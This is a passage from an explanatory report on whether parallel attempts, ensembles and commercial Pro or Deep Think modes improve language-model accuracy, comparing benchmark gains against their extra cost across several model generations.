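Extra computation improves accuracy little on questions that the model already answers correctly. Wunderlich and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B answer each MMLU-Pro question 20 times and sorted the questions by how often the model was right. They averaged the accuracy of all their configurations within each range of computation.

| Computation, relative to one chain | Easy (over 75% right) | Medium (25–75%) | Hard (under 25%) |
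|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 53.0% | 8.4% |
| 1–5 times | 95.6% | 58.6% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 times | 95.4% | 60.4% | 14.7% |
| 15–20 times | 96.6% | 61.5% | 17.4% |

The six-draft ensemble in the worked example falls in the 5–10 range and costs $0.156 more than one call. If it produced the same gains, each additional correct answer would cost about $15.60 on easy questions, $2.10 on medium ones and $2.50 on hard ones. A dollar spent on medium or hard questions would buy six or seven times as many additional correct answers as a dollar spent on easy ones. Most answers to the hard questions would still be wrong, so a stronger model might be a better use of the money there.

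The difficulty is knowing which questions are hard before paying for the ensemble. Answering each question 20 times, as in the study, costs more than the ensemble itself. A usable signal has to be cheap, such as a failed test or a small model trained to predict difficulty. If the program can judge from the first draft whether to continue, and reuses that draft in the ensemble, the average cost is

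C₁ + h·(C − C₁)

where h is the share of questions that go on to the full ensemble. At h = 30%, the worked example costs $0.069 per question, about three times the price of one call. The program also keeps the 20-second wait for the other 70% of questions, although it can't show their first words until it has judged the draft.

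## Do the strongest current models still gain from parallel attempts?

Most of the controlled studies described so far used small models or models at least a year old. For stronger models, the main evidence comes from commercial modes that do extra work on a request and return one answer. Some published results for these modes also give the ordinary model's score, which allows a comparison. In the OpenAI pairs below, the extra work added 1 to 10 points, but within months a newer model scored higher in its ordinary mode.

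### What the makers say about their methods

According to OODA Loop's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI*, Google says that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think explores several ideas at once and then uses the results to choose the best answer. This sounds like a set of proposers followed by a selector or aggregator, but the description doesn't include the number of attempts or whether the last step picks one of the existing answers or writes a new one. The article also calls Deep Think a "multi-agent model", which is a stronger claim than the description it attributes to Google.

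When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the Pro version as the same model with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. OpenAI's later *Using GPT-5.6* is vaguer, saying that pro mode applies "more model work" to a request before returning a single final answer. It adds that developers don't need to ask for several candidate answers, which hints at parallel drafts but would also be true of a mode that simply reasons for longer. OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra Pro* describes the product as the same model as GPT-6 Astra, with far more reasoning tokens per request. The newer Pro modes probably still run attempts in parallel, but these descriptions don't confirm it.

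The GPT-5.6 guide also describes a separate multi-agent feature, in which one instance of the model coordinates several others in parallel and combines their results. OpenAI recommends it for tasks that divide cleanly into independent parts, so it is closer to division of labor than to an ensemble. xAI has sold Heavy versions of its Grok models, and Chinese companies have offered heavy modes for open-weight models. These work on the same general principle as Deep Think.

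OpenAI has changed how it charges for Pro. *GPT-5.4's Higher Performance, Higher Price* lists GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.4 Pro at $30 and $180, 12 times as much. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began charging the model's standard rates for Pro and counting all the tokens from the extra work in the reported usage. GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro therefore have the same list prices ($10 and $50), but OpenRouter warns that a typical Pro request costs several times more. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) reports the same arrangement for the November model.

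Developers give only rough waiting times. Google says a Deep Think answer may take a few minutes. OpenAI says some GPT-5.4 Pro requests take several minutes and suggests running them in the background. If Pro only ran ordinary drafts in parallel and merged them once, it would take roughly twice as long as a single call. OpenRouter warns that Astra Pro takes "much longer", possibly because the individual chains are also longer or because there are several rounds.

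### Gains on visual puzzles

The visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 allow a comparison between companies. Most of the scores come from There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2*, a list of published results, but those for Gemini 3 in ordinary mode and Gemini 3.1 in Deep Think mode come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*.

| Model | Ordinary mode | Pro or Deep Think | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
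| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | 54.2% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 31.1% | 45.1% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 77.1% | 84.6% | 7.5 |

It is unclear why Pro helped GPT-5.4 so much more than GPT-5.2. The list doesn't give the reasoning effort for each run, so part of the gap may come from different settings.

The last row is based on the assumption that Gemini 3.1 Deep Think runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, as its name suggests. Google's table lists Deep Think's 84.6% next to the older Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%, a gap of 53.5 points. If the assumption is right, 46 of those points came from the upgrade from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro and only 7.5 from Deep Think.

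Cost figures for these modes are less certain than the scores. The ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, but it marks some costs as provisional estimates based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices. AIGazine's *GPT-5.4 Models Lead ARC-AGI-2 Performance Rankings* cites ARC Prize data in which the ordinary GPT-5.4 model scored 74.0% at between $1 and $2 per task. If OpenAI billed Pro for about the same number of tokens, its 12-fold price would bring the cost to a rough estimate of $12 to $24 per task. The extra $11 to $22 would have bought 9.3 percentage points, or roughly $120 to $240 per additional solved puzzle, compared with less than $3 per solved puzzle in ordinary mode.

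GPT-5.4 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 result is from 5 March 2026. Seven weeks later, on 23 April, GPT-5.5 achieved the same improvement at lower cost in ordinary mode, scoring 85.0%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes GPT-5.6's cost per task as negligible. A parallel mode could now add at most 5 points to Astra's score, so ARC-AGI-2 is no longer a very useful test of such modes.

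### Gains on a harder benchmark

GeneBench-Pro (Li and Ho, 2026), a set of 129 problems in genomics and related fields, is far from that ceiling. In each problem, an agent receives messy simulated data, has to choose the right analysis, and calculates figures that a program checks against the known answer. A typical problem has six points at which a plausible mistake leads to a wrong result. Li and Ho, who work at OpenAI, tested six models in both modes. The table compares each Pro version with the ordinary model at its best reasoning effort. The last column gives the share of problems that the ordinary model solved in at least one of its repeated runs, where this can be worked out from the paper's text.

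| Model | Ordinary | Pro | Gain (points) | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 8.5% | 3.6 | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 16.3% | 7.4 | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 20.5% | 8.5 | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.5% | 23.6% | 7.1 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23.3% | 28.5% | 5.2 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 31.5% | 2.8 | 54.3% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's genomics paper accidentally reveals a Pro lineup it hasn't announced yet* reports that the gain from parallel attempts shrinks from Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, to Sol, the largest. Across all six models, the gain first grows and then shrinks.

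Sol gained little even though it had room to improve. A perfect selector with enough of Sol's runs to choose from could have reached about 54%, and Pro closed only 11% of the gap between the ordinary score and that ceiling. For GPT-5.5, Pro closed 36% of the corresponding gap. These percentages are approximate because the last column depends on how many times Li and Ho ran each problem.

Better single runs explain some of the decline. GPT-5.6 added a "max" reasoning setting, which raised Sol's score from 26.8% to 28.7%. Pro's lead over the 26.8% score, from the next-highest setting, would have been 4.7 points. But Luna and Terra also had the max setting and gained more from Pro, so the new setting can't be the whole reason.

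The type of mistake may matter more. Li and Ho found that models often noticed a warning sign in the data but didn't change their analysis in response. If most of the drafts make that mistake, voting will reproduce it. The agent never sees the known answer, and an aggregator can't easily test which estimate is right.

The decline may also be partly noise. Sol's 2.8-point gain from Pro is equivalent to fewer than four problems. OpenAI's September tables list ordinary Sol at 32.3% on GeneBench-Pro, 3.6 points above its June score, perhaps because the benchmark or the test setup had changed. That difference is larger than the gain from Pro.

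Li and Ho don't report how many tokens the Pro runs used, saying that comparable figures were unavailable. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI didn't want to share them. The cost can still be expressed in terms of the missing number. Sol at max effort averaged about 33,200 tokens per problem, which at the $20 per million output tokens that OpenAI lists for the model comes to about $0.66. If Pro uses k times as many tokens, each additional correct answer costs

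(k − 1) × $0.66 / 0.028 ≈ $24 × (k − 1)

At five times the tokens, that is about $95, compared with $2.31 per correct answer in ordinary mode.

Pro mode raised scores about as much as moving up to the next model. Luna Pro scored 23.6% and ordinary Terra 23.3%, while Terra Pro scored 28.5% and ordinary Sol 28.7%. Pro on the smaller model is better value only if it costs less per problem than the larger model in ordinary mode, which can't be checked without the missing token counts. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 37.1% in ordinary mode, well above any of these Pro scores.

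### Where repeated attempts still help

The launch tables for GPT-6 Astra contain no scores for Astra Pro, but OpenAI does report results for the ordinary model with several attempts. On SRE-Bench, a model must determine how a compiled program works without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

Both models gained 11 to 13 points from three more attempts, which recovered 93% of the tasks that Astra would miss in a single attempt but only 29% of those that Sol would miss. If Sol had had the same 55.9% chance of solving each task, four attempts would have solved 96% of them. It actually solved 68.7%, so there were many tasks it failed every time. Astra's failures were mostly occasional, and another attempt usually succeeded.

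So a stronger model can gain more from repeated attempts, at least on tasks that are just within its ability. These figures measure coverage, so the user still needs a way to recognise the successful attempt. For a reverse-engineered program, it may be enough to run it and compare its behaviour with the original. An estimate from genomic data has no such check, which may be one reason Sol Pro gained so little on GeneBench-Pro.

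Improvements to single runs often cost less than extra attempts. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 with interactive games. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored roughly three times as high, and wrote fewer tokens, when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long records instead of cutting them off. Four attempts without those settings would have cost more, and each would still have lost earlier reasoning and parts of long records.

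New models can have a similar effect. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier, at less than a third of the cost. That gain is as large as many of the Pro gains above.

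Ensembles have also become more affordable, since a GPT-6.2 Astra run on that test costs at most a third as much as a GPT-6 Astra run. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, GPT-6.2 Sol scored within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra at about one-fifth of the cost. Five Sol attempts would therefore cost about as much as one Astra attempt, and with good tests to choose among the five programs, they would probably gain the half point or less needed to match Astra's score.

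### Mixing current models

The task determines whether current models are similar enough in quality to be worth mixing. In OpenAI's September tables, GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on the software benchmark DeepSWE, close to Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.7%. But on Terminal-Bench Science, Astra scored 64.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 52.6% and Opus 5 30.0%.

Applied to these scores, the condition from Maryanskyy and colleagues shows how well the aggregator must perform. On Terminal-Bench Science, a random choice among the three models' answers would be right 49.1% of the time, 15.5 points below Astra alone. If at least one of the three were right on 80% of the tasks, the aggregator would have to recover half of the gap between 49.1% and 80% just to match a single Astra run. On DeepSWE, a random choice would lower the score by only 0.2 points, so almost any useful aggregator would more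 than make up the difference.

That is still a comparison with one run of the best model, and several runs are harder to beat. On SRE-Bench, Astra's four attempts together solved all but 0.8% of the tasks, so a second model could add almost nothing. The average scores on DeepSWE don't show whether the three models fail on the same tasks. Even if they fail on different ones, the small lead that Chen measured for mixed groups over repeated samples of the best model could disappear if one member falls behind. In Maheswaran and colleagues' test on ARC-AGI-2, adding Gemini 3.0 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the number of merging rounds needed but did not raise the best score.

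### What the hidden methods leave open

A higher Pro score shows that the product as a whole did better, but not that parallel attempts were the reason, because the mode might also use longer reasoning chains, later rounds of revision or a specially trained aggregator. Sol Pro's small gain on GeneBench-Pro is equally hard to interpret. It might mean that parallel drafts no longer help such a model much, or that OpenAI's way of combining them works badly on numerical estimates. OpenAI could also change the method without renaming the product, so an old score may not apply to the current version.

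Since GPT-5.6, customers have been able to test part of this, because the reported usage includes all of Pro's tokens. They can run Pro on a set of questions with known answers, note the average cost, and spend the same amount on separate ordinary calls followed by a vote or a merge. They can also compare a single run at maximum effort, which usually costs less. If the separate calls do as well as Pro, its hidden method has no advantage over the published ones on those questions. If Pro does better, it is worth buying, but the test doesn't show why it did better.
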